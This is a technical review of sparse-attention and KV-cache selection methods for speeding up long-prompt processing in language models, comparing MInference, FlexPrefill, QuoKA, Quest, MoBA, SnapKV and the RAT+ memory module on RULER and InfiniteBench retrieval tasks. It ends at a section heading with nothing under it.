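*MInference 1.0* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses the time a model takes to process a long prompt. Llama-3-8B took 30 minutes to process a million-token prompt on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, and attention accounted for over 90% of that time. The paper treats attention as a table with one row per query and one column per key. In a 128K-token prompt, the 4,096 strongest columns, about 3% of them, held 96.8% of the attention. The same column positions held only 83.7% in a different prompt, so a method has to find the strongest columns anew for each prompt.

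MInference's main pattern, Vertical-Slash, finds them from a small sample of queries:

1. The head computes the attention weights that the last 64 tokens of the prompt give to all keys.
2. It adds up the weights in each column and picks the columns with the highest totals.
3. It adds up the weights along each diagonal, which joins all query-key pairs that are the same distance apart, and picks the highest of these too.
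4. Every query in the prompt reads the chosen columns that come before it and the entries at the chosen distances behind it.

If MInference picks a distance of 200 for the head, for example, token 10,000 reads token 9,800 and token 10,001 reads token 9,801. The code covers the diagonals with tiles of 64 by 64 pairs, so each query also reads some tokens near the chosen one. Picking columns resembles SnapKV's vote, but MInference deletes nothing, and it uses the sample to determine what tens of thousands of earlier queries may read.

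The second pattern, Block-Sparse, selects keys separately for each part of the prompt. The head splits both queries and keys into blocks of 64, averages each block, and scores every pair of averages. Each query block then reads its 100 highest-scoring key blocks, or 6,400 tokens. Because the method averages both sides, a block's score is the mean of 4,096 individual scores. A single strong match raises it by only 1/4,096 of the match's size, compared with 1/64 if each query were scored separately against the averaged keys.

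Some heads use a third, fixed pattern like StreamingLLM's, which covers the opening tokens and a recent window. A search that takes about 15 minutes assigns a pattern to each head in advance. It runs the model on one 30,000-token lookup prompt and keeps the setting whose output is closest to that of full attention. The search assigned Vertical-Slash to more than 90% of heads.

### Two questions in one prompt

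Shared columns cause trouble when parts of the prompt need different facts. Suppose a manual gives a gate code, 7, and a room number, 3. The prompt asks for the gate code, continues with a page of other instructions and then asks for the room number. Only the second question falls within the last 64 tokens. With full attention, one head would give these weights:

| Query | Weight on "7" | Weight on "3" |
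|---|---|---|
| end of the first question | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| end of the second question | 0.02 | 0.80 |

If the head has room for only one column, MInference selects "3" based on the sample and uses that column for the whole prompt. The model can then read the answer to the second question while processing that question. While processing the first question, it can read "3" but not "7", so it computes that question's stored entries without the code. If the model then generates with full attention, it can still read "7", but anything later in the prompt that relied on the first answer may already be wrong.

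A sample that covered both questions would score the two columns equally, and a budget of two columns would be enough for both. But every further question needs its own column, which all later queries have to read. Block-Sparse avoids this conflict because the two questions fall into different query blocks, but it works only if the right key block can be identified from the averages.

Nawrot and colleagues' measurements support the point about sample size. Vertical-Slash did best with a sample of 512 tokens on retrieval tasks and 256 on the others. The question and instructions averaged 338 tokens in a needle task that asks for four values and 458 in a task with 16 questions about a story, so a 64-token sample would miss most of them in both tasks.

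In *FlexPrefill*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the sample misses the question entirely, by sampling queries from the middle of the prompt instead of the end. Llama 3.1 8B's RULER score fell from 94.7 to 38.5 at 16K tokens and from 79.1 to 10.6 at 128K. The model generated its answers with full attention, but this did not make up for reading the prompt with the wrong columns.

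Systems that process a prompt in chunks have the same difficulty. The *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) describes combining MInference with chunks of 32,768 tokens and sampling the last 64 tokens of each chunk, because the end of the prompt is not yet available. Each chunk gets its own columns, but in most chunks the sample is whatever text happens to come last.

### MInference's results from 2024

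Jiang and colleagues measured prefill speedups of 1.8 times at 100K tokens, 4.1 times at 300K and 10 times at 1M, where prefill time fell from 30 minutes to 3. At 10K tokens the speedup nearly disappeared, because building the selection took 30% of the time.

The retrieval tests come from InfiniteBench, whose prompts average 214K tokens. Two of the tests hide a passkey or a number in the prompt, and a third asks for the value of one key in a long list of key-value pairs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a version of Llama-3-8B that accepts 262K tokens. In every row, the model generated its answers with full attention.

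| Prefill method | Passkey | Number | Key-value pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100 | 100 | 14.4 |
| MInference | 100 | 100 | 12.8 |
| Vertical-Slash only | 100 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Block-Sparse only | 59.5 | 60.3 | 0.0 |
| MInference with fixed positions | 92.4 | 96.3 | 0.2 |

MInference and its simpler variants scored almost the same on the two easy tasks. They differed more on the key-value task, though even the full-attention model mostly failed it. Block-Sparse alone retrieved nothing on that task, but adding it to a few heads more than doubled the score of Vertical-Slash.

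Jiang and colleagues also combined MInference with SnapKV, which deletes cache entries before generation. They report that performance was nearly unchanged on most tasks. The passkey and number scores stayed at 100, but the key-value score fell from 12.8 to 2.0. SnapKV also lowered the key-value score with full attention in prefill, from 14.4 to 1.8, so deletion caused the loss.

### FlexPrefill: covering a share of the attention

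MInference gives a head the same settings for every prompt. FlexPrefill, developed at ByteDance and elsewhere, adjusts both the pattern and the amount while it runs. Each head takes four steps:

1. It computes the true attention weights of the last 128 prompt tokens and adds them up over key blocks of 128.
2. It estimates the same distribution cheaply, by averaging the 128 queries into one and the keys of each block into one.
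3. It compares the two with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions. Below 0.1, it trusts the averages and picks key blocks for each block of queries. Otherwise it picks columns and diagonals from the sample.
4. It adds the highest-scoring blocks or lines until they cover a share γ of the estimated attention, such as 95%.

The threshold has a simple justification. If the entries a query reads hold a share a of its true attention, the dropped error and the renormalisation error are each at most 1 − a times the length of the longest value vector. The total error is therefore bounded by

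$$\lVert z - \tilde{z} \rVert \le 2(1 - a)\,\max_j \lVert v_j \rVert$$

Lai and colleagues derive a version of the bound that adds up the lengths of all the values, which is usually much looser. Both bounds require the true share for the given query, but FlexPrefill estimates it from other queries or from block averages.

A selection can also cover most of a head's attention and still miss a fact. If a head gives 96% of its attention to the opening token and 3% to a digit, the opening token alone meets a threshold of 95%. Nawrot and colleagues suspect that this explains why FlexPrefill's adaptive budgets did no better than Vertical-Slash with equal ones. Lai and colleagues set a minimum of 1,024 tokens per head, which raised the average RULER score of Llama 3.1 8B from 84.8 to 88.4 at γ = 0.9.

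The same model shows how the threshold trades accuracy for speed. The speedup is for attention alone.

| γ | RULER, 32K | RULER, 128K | Speedup at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 87.3 | 78.1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 89.4 | 79.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 88.0 | 77.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 87.7 | 71.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.6 | 82.2 | 62.0 | 9.8 |

On InfiniteBench, FlexPrefill with γ = 0.95 retrieved 98.6% of passkeys, against 99.2% for full attention and 56.8% for MInference with its recommended settings. On key-value pairs, FlexPrefill scored 44%, full attention 60% and MInference 14%. With a base model that could do the task, sparse prefill lost much more accuracy than the 2024 results suggested. But on GLM-4-9B, both sparse methods beat full attention on the same task.

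Switching between patterns contributed little. Turning it off lowered Llama's average RULER score from 89.2 to 89.1, and most heads used columns and diagonals anyway. FlexPrefill is therefore mostly Vertical-Slash with a variable budget.

Other methods improve the quick estimate. *XAttention* (2025) replaces block averages with sums of pair scores along antidiagonals, the lines that slope up to the right across a tile. A strong column crosses each antidiagonal, so it shows up without computing the whole tile. *POEM* (2026) also considers how much a block would change the head's output, because a block can receive a lot of attention and still add little new content. It reports attention up to 6.5 times faster on 128K-token prompts. *UniPrefill* (2026) drops unselected tokens from all later layers too, which saves work outside attention but leaves those layers unable to read a token dropped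 by mistake.

### QuoKA: picking the queries first

Jones, Park and colleagues (2026), in *QuoKA*, change which queries make up the sample. Their method, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, comes from Qualcomm and suits devices with little memory, which read a prompt in small chunks. In the main tests a chunk has 128 tokens. For each chunk, every layer does the following:

1. It averages the chunk's queries and keeps the 16 queries that point least in the same direction as the average.
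2. It scores all earlier keys against these 16 by cosine similarity, the inner product after scaling both vectors to length 1. It averages the scores of query heads that share keys.
3. It gives each key its highest score from any of the 16 queries.
4. It picks the keys with the highest scores, up to the budget, and all 128 queries read those entries along with the chunk itself.

Jones and colleagues chose unusual queries because, in the heads they examined, queries close to the average attended to the same few keys, while unusual ones matched many more. Taking the maximum helps with prompts like the one with two questions, because a strong match with either question gives a key a high score when both fall in one chunk. If they fall in different chunks, each gets its own selection. On Llama 3.2 3B at 32K tokens, taking the maximum scored 52.5 on RULER, compared with 45.5 for taking the average.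 Cosine similarity also beat the plain inner product, which scored 46.2.

QuoKA selects single tokens, and selecting them takes considerable computation. It scores 16 of every 128 queries against every earlier key. At 64K tokens, this produces 268 million scores, an eighth as many as full attention, before averaging over heads reduces the number. Jones and colleagues describe prefill computation as sub-quadratic, but with a fixed chunk and sample size, the number of scores still grows with the square of the prompt length.

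In their needle test, Llama 3.2 3B had to find one hidden sentence in texts of up to 30K tokens with a budget of 2,048. QuoKA came close to full attention at nearly all lengths and depths, while most other selection methods failed on many of the prompts. The same model with the same budget lost more than 10 points on RULER at 32K tokens, so the single needle hid a sizeable loss on harder tasks. Qwen3-4B held up better, as its RULER scores show:

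| Budget (tokens) | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 93.3 | 91.7 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| 4,096 | 93.3 | 91.8 | 91.1 | 87.7 |
| 2,048 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 88.9 | 85.2 |
| 1,024 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 74.8 |

The published scores average all of RULER's tasks, so they don't show how much of the loss came from the needle tasks. Qwen3-4B scored 87.9 at 32K in a setup that used a quarter of the cache at every length, during both prefill and generation.

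The choice of queries makes a large difference. With a budget of 1,024 at 32K tokens, a method that samples 16 queries uniformly from each chunk scored 40.7 on Qwen3-4B, while QuoKA scored 74.8. SnapKV scored 10.1, probably because reading in chunks forces it to delete entries before the question arrives.

On an A100, QuoKA made attention five times faster at 30K tokens and cut the time to the first output token to a third at 50K. Both comparisons are with full attention over the same 128-token chunks. A server that reads the prompt in larger chunks starts from a faster baseline and would probably gain less.

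## Quest, MoBA and SnapKV on the same retrieval test

The scores in the earlier sections come from different models, prompt lengths and budgets, so they can't be used to rank Quest, MoBA and SnapKV. In May 2026, Wei and Gulcehre ran all three on the same models and the same eight RULER needle tasks. Quest failed mainly when the prompt was full of similar needles, and SnapKV failed mainly when the answer was a long string. MoBA did best on the hardest task under the tightest budget, but the test was easier for it because it selects only while the model processes the prompt.

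### Models and settings

The experiment used two pairs of models with about seven billion weights each. In each pair, one model has standard attention and the other adds a memory module called RAT+. The first pair comes from an earlier paper, also called *RAT+* (Wei and Gulcehre, 2026), which trained both models from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The standard model in the second pair is OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI trained on up to five trillion tokens. Wei and Gulcehre made its RAT+ version by adding the memory module and training for another 10 billion tokens.

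All prompts had 4,096 tokens, and each task had 500 test examples. Before testing, Wei and Gulcehre fine-tuned every model on about 7 million tokens of practice examples from the same task generator, because the models trained from scratch had never learned to follow instructions. This taught the models the question format, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from the KV-cache selection than from a misread question. The paper gives no full-cache scores for these models, but OLMo2-7B with MoBA scored at least 99.4% on all eight tasks at a budget of 1/4, so that model can do the tasks.

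The budgets were 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 of the prompt. Quest and MoBA selected 16, 8 or 4 blocks of 64 tokens. SnapKV kept 1,024, 512 or 256 tokens per head and used the last 64 prompt tokens as its window.

Quest ran under harder settings than in Tang and colleagues' tests, with blocks of 64 tokens instead of 16 and selection in every layer, including the first two. Wei and Gulcehre chose the larger blocks because they take less computation to score and are faster to read from memory.

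### Scores with standard attention

The table shows the results for OLMo2-7B without the memory module, as percentages rounded to one decimal.

| Task | Quest, 1/4 | Quest, 1/8 | Quest, 1/16 | MoBA, 1/4 | MoBA, 1/8 | MoBA, 1/16 | SnapKV, 1/4 | SnapKV, 1/8 | SnapKV, 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-1 (number in filler) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 90.6 | 95.4 | 84.2 | 28.8 |
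| S-2 (number in essays) | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97.6 | 100 | 99.8 | 97 |
| S-3 (UUID in essays) | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 95.2 | 28 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| MK-1 (one of four numbers) | 100 | 99.2 | 76.4 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 | 99.6 | 97.8 |
| MK-2 (number, only needles) | 93.8 | 87.2 | 68 | 99.8 | 91.8 | 63.4 | 100 | 100 | 0.4 |
| MK-3 (UUID, only needles) | 79.6 | 28.2 | 1 | 99.4 | 90.4 | 53.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
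| MV (four numbers, one key) | 100 | 98.6 | 63.7 | 100 | 99.4 | 90.5 | 82.3 | 61.4 | 34.9 |
| MQ (four numbers, four keys) | 100 | 99.6 | 82.8 | 100 | 99.7 | 97.6 | 100 | 98.6 | 84 |

With 500 examples, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so small differences mean little. The MV and MQ scores appear to be the share of the four numbers that the model returned. A score of 63.7% on MV would therefore mean that the model returned about two and a half of the four numbers on average, and returned all four in fewer than 63.7% of the examples.

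Budget size matters most on the tasks with UUIDs or many needles. Quest scored 100% on S-1 at every budget, but its MK-3 score fell from 79.6% to 1% as the budget shrank. Even with a quarter of the cache, SnapKV lost nearly all the UUIDs, although it returned every number in S-2, MK-1 and MK-2.

Some of the finer differences depend on the model. With OLMo2-7B and a budget of 1/16, SnapKV found a number far less often in filler than in essays (28.8% against 97%). With the standard model trained on 100 billion tokens, it did better in filler (39.2% against 8.2%). SnapKV's accuracy on MK-2 dropped abruptly only with OLMo2-7B, from 100% at 1/8 to 0.4% at 1/16. With the other model it fell gradually, from 50% to 19% to 5%.

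### A long string needs every token

S-2 and S-3 differ only in what the model has to copy, which is a seven-digit number in S-2 and a UUID in S-3. At a budget of 1/4, SnapKV scored 100% on the number and 28% on the UUID.

If a head keeps each token of a string with probability p, independently of the others, it keeps all m tokens with probability

$$P = p^m$$

The number of tokens depends on the tokeniser. Three and seven are plausible for a seven-digit number, and about twenty for a UUID.

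| Chance of keeping one token | 3 tokens | 7 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

A selector that keeps each needed token with a probability of 95% therefore keeps only about a third of 20-token strings intact. To keep 90% of them intact, it would need a per-token probability of 99.5%. By the same calculation, SnapKV's 28% on S-3 corresponds to a per-token probability of 94%, and its 0.8% on MK-3 to 79%.

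SnapKV's choices of which tokens to keep are only approximately independent. If it kept each token of a number independently with the same probability of 0.94, it would keep about 83% of three-token numbers whole, but it scored 100% on S-2. Pooling probably explains the difference, because the few tokens it protects can cover a whole number but only the start of a UUID.

Another result suggests that scattered gaps cause the loss of exact strings. In the *RAT+* paper, Wei and Gulcehre compared SnapKV with StreamingLLM on a RAT+ model with 1.5 billion weights, letting each method keep 1,024 of 4,096 tokens. StreamingLLM, which keeps only the first and latest tokens regardless of the question, returned 33.6% of UUIDs on S-3, while SnapKV returned 13.2%. An unbroken window keeps either a whole string or none of it, so StreamingLLM succeeds roughly as often as the needle falls within the window.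 On S-1, where the answer is short, SnapKV did better, with 57.6% against 24.8%.

Quest chooses blocks again for every token, so it can miss the right block on any token it copies. Its score of 97.4% on S-3 at a budget of 1/16 corresponds to about 99.9% accuracy on each of the 20 tokens. Its score of 1% on MK-3 corresponds to 79% per token. The string is the same length in both tasks, so Quest's lower score on MK-3 comes from the other needles.

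### Similar needles and four blocks

In MK-2, every sentence pairs a word with a number. If each sentence takes about 20 tokens, a prompt holds about 200 sentences, or about three per 64-token block. Quest scores each block using two summary vectors that mix the keys of those three sentences. Because the other 63 blocks contain nearly the same words, Quest has many chances to score a wrong block too high.

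MK-3 makes the ranking harder in two ways. Its labels are UUIDs too, so the fragments of the label in the question look much like those in every other needle, and are harder to tell apart than a word such as "penguin". The model also has to find the right block about 20 times in a row. A 20-token value crosses the boundary between two blocks about 30% of the time, and then the selector has to find both.

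Quest also did worse on MK-1 with fewer blocks. With OLMo2-7B, its score fell from 99.2% with eight blocks to 76.4% with four, while its score on S-2, which has a single number, stayed at 99% or above. This may be because Wei and Gulcehre always include the first block and those nearest the current token, which would leave Quest fewer than four blocks to choose if these count towards the total. They don't say whether they do.

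If the always-included blocks count toward the four, at most two places remain for blocks chosen by score, and four needles can't all fit. If they don't count, a query reads at least six blocks, and the budget is at least 3/32 instead of 1/16. The paper's definitions favour the first reading. It defines the budget as the fraction of entries a query reads, and four blocks of 64 entries are exactly 1/16 of 4,096. Its formula also selects exactly K blocks, but doesn't mention the always-included ones.

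The original designs, which Wei and Gulcehre say they follow, don't settle the question either. Tang and colleagues' Quest reserves no places. Lu and colleagues' MoBA always reads the query's own block, but its pseudocode handles that block in a separate step from the top-k choice, and it has no rule for the first block. Shi and colleagues count the query's own block among MoBA's k. Nawrot and colleagues always include the current token's block in their own version of Quest.

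The scores don't show whether reserved blocks count toward the total. If they do, reading eight blocks leaves six places for the four needles and reading four leaves only two, which would fit the drop on MK-1. But a shortage of places can't be the whole explanation, because the standard model trained on 100 billion tokens scored 99.6% on MK-1, also with four blocks.

### What Quest loses with blocks of 64

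Quest's score of 1% on MK-3 also depends on the block size. In the *RAT+* paper, Wei and Gulcehre ran Quest with both sizes on a standard-attention model with 1.5 billion weights. The table adds the share of the cache that each setting reads, including the summaries, calculated with the formula from the Quest section.

| Block size | Blocks read | Entries read | Share read, with summaries | S-3 | MK-2 | MK-3 |
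|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 1,024 | 31% | 100 | 99.6 | 85.2 |
| 64 | 16 | 1,024 | 27% | 99 | 63.2 | 15.2 |
| 16 | 16 | 256 | 13% | 99.4 | 71.2 | 5.4 |
| 64 | 8 | 512 | 14% | 85.8 | 20.6 | 0.2 |

With the same 1,024 entries, the smaller blocks raised the MK-3 score from 15.2% to 85.2%. The summaries of small blocks take more memory traffic, but even in the last two rows, which read about the same amount in total, blocks of 16 did better on all three tasks. Nawrot and colleagues also settled on 16 after trying several block sizes for their own comparison.

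Wei and Gulcehre tested the smaller blocks on the 7B models only at an extreme budget of four 16-token blocks, or 1/64 of the prompt. With OLMo2-7B, this scored 96.6% on MK-1, against 76.4% for four 64-token blocks, which hold four times as many entries. It also scored higher on MV and MQ, but lower on S-3 (70.4% against 97.4%) and MK-2 (44.6% against 68%). Smaller blocks make it easier to separate a few needles, but with only four small blocks the selector has less room for error while the model copies a UUID.

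### MoBA selects in a different phase

At a budget of 1/16, MoBA scored 53.6% on MK-3 and Quest 1%. The two methods saved work in different phases, so these scores don't show that average keys are better at finding UUIDs. Quest's budget applied while the model wrote the answer, but MoBA's applied only while the model read the prompt, so a block missed then was still in the cache when the model looked up each digit.

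*RAT+* (Wei and Gulcehre) tests MoBA in both phases on the 1.5B model, and its general settings indicate that Quest ran in both phases too. With 16 blocks of 16 tokens, MoBA returned 56% of UUIDs on S-3 and Quest returned 99.4%. On MV, MoBA scored 48.1% and Quest 94%. Both mostly failed MK-3, where MoBA scored 6.2% and Quest 5.4%. With 16 blocks of 64 tokens, MoBA was still well behind on S-3 and MV but slightly ahead on MK-3, with 22.6% against 15.2%. MoBA's average keys lost most of their lead once the model also had to generate the answer under the budget.

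MoBA's accuracy depended more on the number of blocks it read than on the number of tokens. With OLMo2-7B, reading four blocks of 64 tokens scored 63.4% on MK-2 and 53.6% on MK-3. Doubling the block size to 128 raised the scores by about 3 points, to 66% and 56.6%. Reading eight blocks of 64 instead, which is the same number of tokens, raised them by 28 points on MK-2 and 37 on MK-3.

### A decaying memory over keys and values

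Wei and Gulcehre's main purpose was to test whether RAT+ helps all three selectors. RAT+ mixes each token's key and value with those of the tokens before it, before attention uses them. For the token at position t, it computes

$$\tilde{v}_t = g_t \odot \tilde{v}_{t-1} + (1 - g_t) \odot v_t, \qquad \tilde{k}_t = g_t \odot \tilde{k}_{t-1} + (1 - g_t) \odot k_t$$

The gate g is a vector that the model computes from its input. Each of its numbers sets how much of the running mix to keep in one dimension, so some dimensions can drop old content at once while others hold it for dozens of tokens. If the gate had the constant value g, the content of a token s positions back would have the weight

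$$(1 - g)\, g^{s}$$

The weights shrink by the same factor at each step, which is why Wei and Gulcehre call this an exponentially decaying memory.

Suppose the prompt contains "The gate code is 7." and the selector drops the entry for "7" but keeps the one for the full stop. In an ordinary model, the head loses the digit. With a gate of 0.5, the stored value of the full stop is half its own content, a quarter the content of "7" and an eighth the content of "is", so the head can still recover something of the digit. Only entries after the digit can help in this way, because a token can't carry content from later tokens.

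The keys benefit in the same way. A digit's key contains some of the words that introduce the number, so a query for those words is more likely to match the digit's block. The trained key filter described in the section on MoBA is similar, but it mixes in only the last 3 or 5 keys and doesn't change the values.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to use the memory, because full attention can already reach every token. In *RAT+*, Wei and Gulcehre therefore trained on each batch in two modes. Tokens read all entries in the first mode, but only every 64th entry and their own in the second, so the memory was the main way to get content from the tokens in between. When a standard 1.5B model had to read only every 64th entry, its perplexity rose from 7.4 to 129, even after a billion tokens of further training. The RAT+ model's perplexity rose from 7.4 to 7.7.

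With the memory, the selectors lost much less. These are the scores for OLMo2-7B at a budget of 1/16:

| Method | Model | S-1 | S-3 | MK-1 | MK-2 | MK-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quest | standard | 100 | 97.4 | 76.4 | 68 | 1 |
| Quest | RAT+ | 100 | 96.2 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 12.4 |
| MoBA | standard | 90.6 | 95.2 | 91.2 | 63.4 | 53.6 |
| MoBA | RAT+ | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 85.6 | 94.8 |
| SnapKV | standard | 28.8 | 2.4 | 97.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
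| SnapKV | RAT+ | 100 | 3.2 | 100 | 100 | 32 |

The paper's text reports that Quest rose from 76.4% to 99.4% on MK-2 and from 68% to 98.6% on MK-3, but its full table lists these scores under MK-1 and MK-2, respectively. On MK-3, the hardest task, Quest scored only 12.4% at this budget.

SnapKV gained the most. On MK-3 with a budget of 1/4, its score rose from 0.8% to 98.4%. For the models trained from scratch, its average over the eight tasks rose by 34 points at 1/4 and 40 points at 1/8. But at 1/16, it returned only 3.2% of the UUIDs in S-3 with OLMo2-7B.

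The memory adds a small amount of computation, and a finished model can't use it without more training. Adding it to OLMo2-7B took about ten hours on 64 GPUs. In the *RAT+* timings, the memory roughly doubled attention time during prefill on 4K-token sequences, from 16 to 32 milliseconds for a batch of 262K tokens. On a single 262K-token sequence, it added only 5%, because the memory's computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while attention's grows with the square of the length.

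### Counting misses with the strict hit rate

Wei and Gulcehre had two explanations for the gains. The memory could help the selector pick the right entries, or it could let the selected entries make up for the missed ones. They tested the first explanation with the strict hit rate, which counts a head as successful on an example only if it can read the required answer entry at every decoding step, so a head that finds 19 of 20 tokens scores 0. SnapKV selects the same entries for every step, so its hit rate measures whether the whole answer survived in that head. For Quest, which selects again at each step, it measures whether every selection included the right block. Wei and Gulcehre left MoBA out because its choices during prefill don't correspond to individual answer tokens.

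Among the 50 heads with the highest hit rates in each model, the RAT+ heads scored higher, especially in the settings where accuracy had risen most. The hit rates show that an ordinary model's best heads often have no access to the entry that holds the answer, so it is missing before softmax assigns any weight.

The *RAT+* paper gives numbers for the 1.5B models, using a looser definition based on whether the needed token falls within the selected blocks. For each task, the table shows the best head and the model's accuracy with Quest.

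| Task and blocks | Model | Best head's hit rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MK-2, 16 blocks of 64 | standard | 89.2% | 57.4% |
| MK-2, 16 blocks of 64 | RAT+ | 97.0% | 93.8% |
| MK-3, 16 blocks of 16 | standard | 75.8% | 5.4% |
| MK-3, 16 blocks of 16 | RAT+ | 99.8% | 94.8% |

(Another table in the same paper gives 63.2% instead of 57.4% for the standard model on MK-2.) On MK-3, the hit rate was 76% but accuracy was only 5%. If the hit rate is per token, this fits the calculation for long strings. If each of twenty tokens independently had a 0.758 chance of success, all of them would succeed in 0.4% of cases, and using several heads could raise that to a few percent if some heads find tokens that others miss.

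However, a high hit rate doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a head can read the right entry and still give most of its attention to a decoy. The model can also answer correctly when heads score 0 on the strict measure, for example if one head reads only the first half of a number and another reads only the second.

### Random selection and information in the neighbours

For the second explanation, Wei and Gulcehre removed the selector. At a budget of 1/4, each method read a random set of blocks, or of single tokens for SnapKV. Any gain from the memory then couldn't come from better choices. They repeated each test with five random seeds and averaged the scores. These are the results for OLMo2-7B:

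| Method | Selection | Model | S-1 | S-3 | MK-1 | MK-2 | MK-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quest | its own | standard | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 93.8 | 79.6 |
| Quest | random | standard | 48.4 | 0.9 | 53.4 | 63.3 | 0.1 |
| Quest | random | RAT+ | 83.8 | 30.0 | 84.9 | 91.5 | 10.1 |
| MoBA | its own | standard | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| MoBA | random | standard | 58.9 | 79.7 | 73.6 | 77.4 | 65.1 |
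| MoBA | random | RAT+ | 99.4 | 95.6 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 85.7 |
| SnapKV | its own | standard | 95.4 | 28 | 100 | 100 | 0.8 |
| SnapKV | random | standard | 43.9 | 2.6 | 63.2 | 73.6 | 0.6 |
| SnapKV | random | RAT+ | 98.4 | 71.7 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 35.6 |

Even the standard model answered about half of the short-number questions correctly when reading random blocks. This is plausible if each head draws its own set of blocks. Suppose five heads can copy a given token and each reads a random quarter of the prompt. At least one of them has the right entry 76% of the time. All the tokens of a three-token number are then available in 44% of cases, and all the tokens of a 20-token string in 0.4%. The measured scores for Quest are close to this, at 48.4% on S-1 and 0.9% on S-3.

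With blocks chosen at random, MoBA scored 65.1% on MK-3 and Quest scored 0.1%. Poor selection during prefill evidently does much less harm when the model can read the whole cache afterwards. This is a further reason not to credit MoBA's high scores to its selection rule.

The memory raised the random-selection scores for every method and task. For short numbers, it made up for much of the selector's contribution. For UUIDs, it helped Quest less. On MK-3, Quest scored 10.1% with random blocks and 99.8% with its own selector, both on the same RAT+ model. The neighbours can occasionally supply a missing digit, but copying a long string under a budget still usually requires finding the right block.

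SnapKV with random tokens and RAT+ returned 71.7% of the UUIDs in S-3, while SnapKV's own votes on the standard model returned 28%. Random single tokens work well with the memory because they are spread through the whole prompt. If a digit is missing, there is a 94% chance that a head kept at least one of the ten tokens after it. With blocks of 64, the nearest surviving neighbour may be much further away. Wei and Gulcehre suggest that SnapKV did better than Quest in this test because Quest draws a new random set at every step, which adds more noise. Both effects could contribute.

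*RAT+* tested Quest on its own 1.5B model. Quest scored 57.4% on MK-2 and 11% on MK-3 when it read eight blocks of 64. The scores rose to 97.4% and 79.6% when each query also read the last entry of each remaining block, which added only 56 entries. Those entries helped because the model's memory had gathered content from each whole block into its last entry.

Part of the RAT+ models' gain came from practice at reading few entries, not from the memory itself. In the *RAT+* paper, Wei and Gulcehre repeated Quest's test after fine-tuning without the mode that reads every 64th entry. With 16 blocks of 64, the MK-2 score fell from 93.8% to 76.8%, compared with 63.2% for the standard model. More than half of the improvement on this task therefore depended on practising sparse reading on the same kind of question. If the 7B models had the same fine-tuning, part of their gain also came from this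 practice.

### Short prompts and synthetic tasks

Wei and Gulcehre tested only RULER's needle tasks, with inputs of at most 4,096 tokens. They chose synthetic tasks partly because they could generate as many examples as they needed to train the new memory weights. The fine-tuning makes the comparison between models fairer, but the scores are for models trained on this exact kind of question. A pretrained model without this fine-tuning may do worse, with or without a selector.

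At 65,536 tokens, a budget of 1/16 covers 64 blocks, compared with four at 4K, so reserved blocks take up little of it. But the method then has to pick the right block out of 1,024 instead of 64, and we can't tell from the 4K scores which effect is stronger.

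## The Sparse Frontier comparison of six methods

Wei and Gulcehre used prompts of 4,096 tokens, and every task was to find a hidden string. The Sparse Frontier, by Nawrot and colleagues, tests six methods on nine tasks, with prompts of 16K to 128K tokens. Some of the tasks require the model to read most of the text or connect facts far apart in it. The paper is the largest comparison so far of methods that need no retraining, and its final version appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026.

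### Models, methods and tasks

The study covers the open model families Qwen 2.5 (7 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion). In Gemma 3, five of every six layers already read only the latest 1,024 tokens, so Nawrot and colleagues applied the methods only to the remaining layers. They ran 128K-token prompts only with Vertical-Slash and Quest on Qwen and Llama.

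Vertical-Slash, Block-Sparse and FlexPrefill speed up prefill. The first two are the main patterns of MInference. SnapKV, Ada-SnapKV and Quest speed up decoding. Ada-SnapKV is a version of SnapKV that divides its budget unequally among the heads. Nawrot and colleagues tested the two phases separately, with budgets down to 1/20.

The Sparse Frontier tuned each method on the 7B Qwen model with 16K-token prompts from the same nine tasks, and changed some of the original settings as a result. Block-Sparse used blocks of 16 tokens instead of 64. SnapKV used a window of 256 tokens and averaged votes over 21 positions, whereas Li and colleagues had used windows of up to 64 and pooled over at most 13.

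The Sparse Frontier groups its tasks by scope, which is how much of the text the model must process, and dispersion, which is how hard it is to find the necessary information.

| Group | Task | What the model must return |
|---|---|---|
| One question | QuALITY, TOEFL | the right choice for a question about one numbered document among many |
| One question | SQuAD | a short answer about one numbered document among many |
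| Several questions | RULER needles | the values of four keys in a text made of random key-value pairs |
| Several questions | Story Retrieval | 16 facts from named chapters of a long story |
| High scope | RULER common words | the ten words that occur 30 times in a list where all others occur three times |
| High scope | Story Filtering | the three chapters in which nobody buys anything |
| High dispersion | RULER variable tracking | every variable that leads to a given number through a chain of assignments |
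| High dispersion | Story Multi-hop | the item a character acquired just before a given item |

The three story tasks are new. A program generates chapters in which a traveller reaches a city, talks to someone and trades an item, so the text reads like prose but can be any length. Scores run from 0 to 1. Each setting had 100 prompts for Qwen and 50 for the other models, so the standard error of a single score can be up to 0.05 for Qwen and 0.07 for the others.

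### Results by task group

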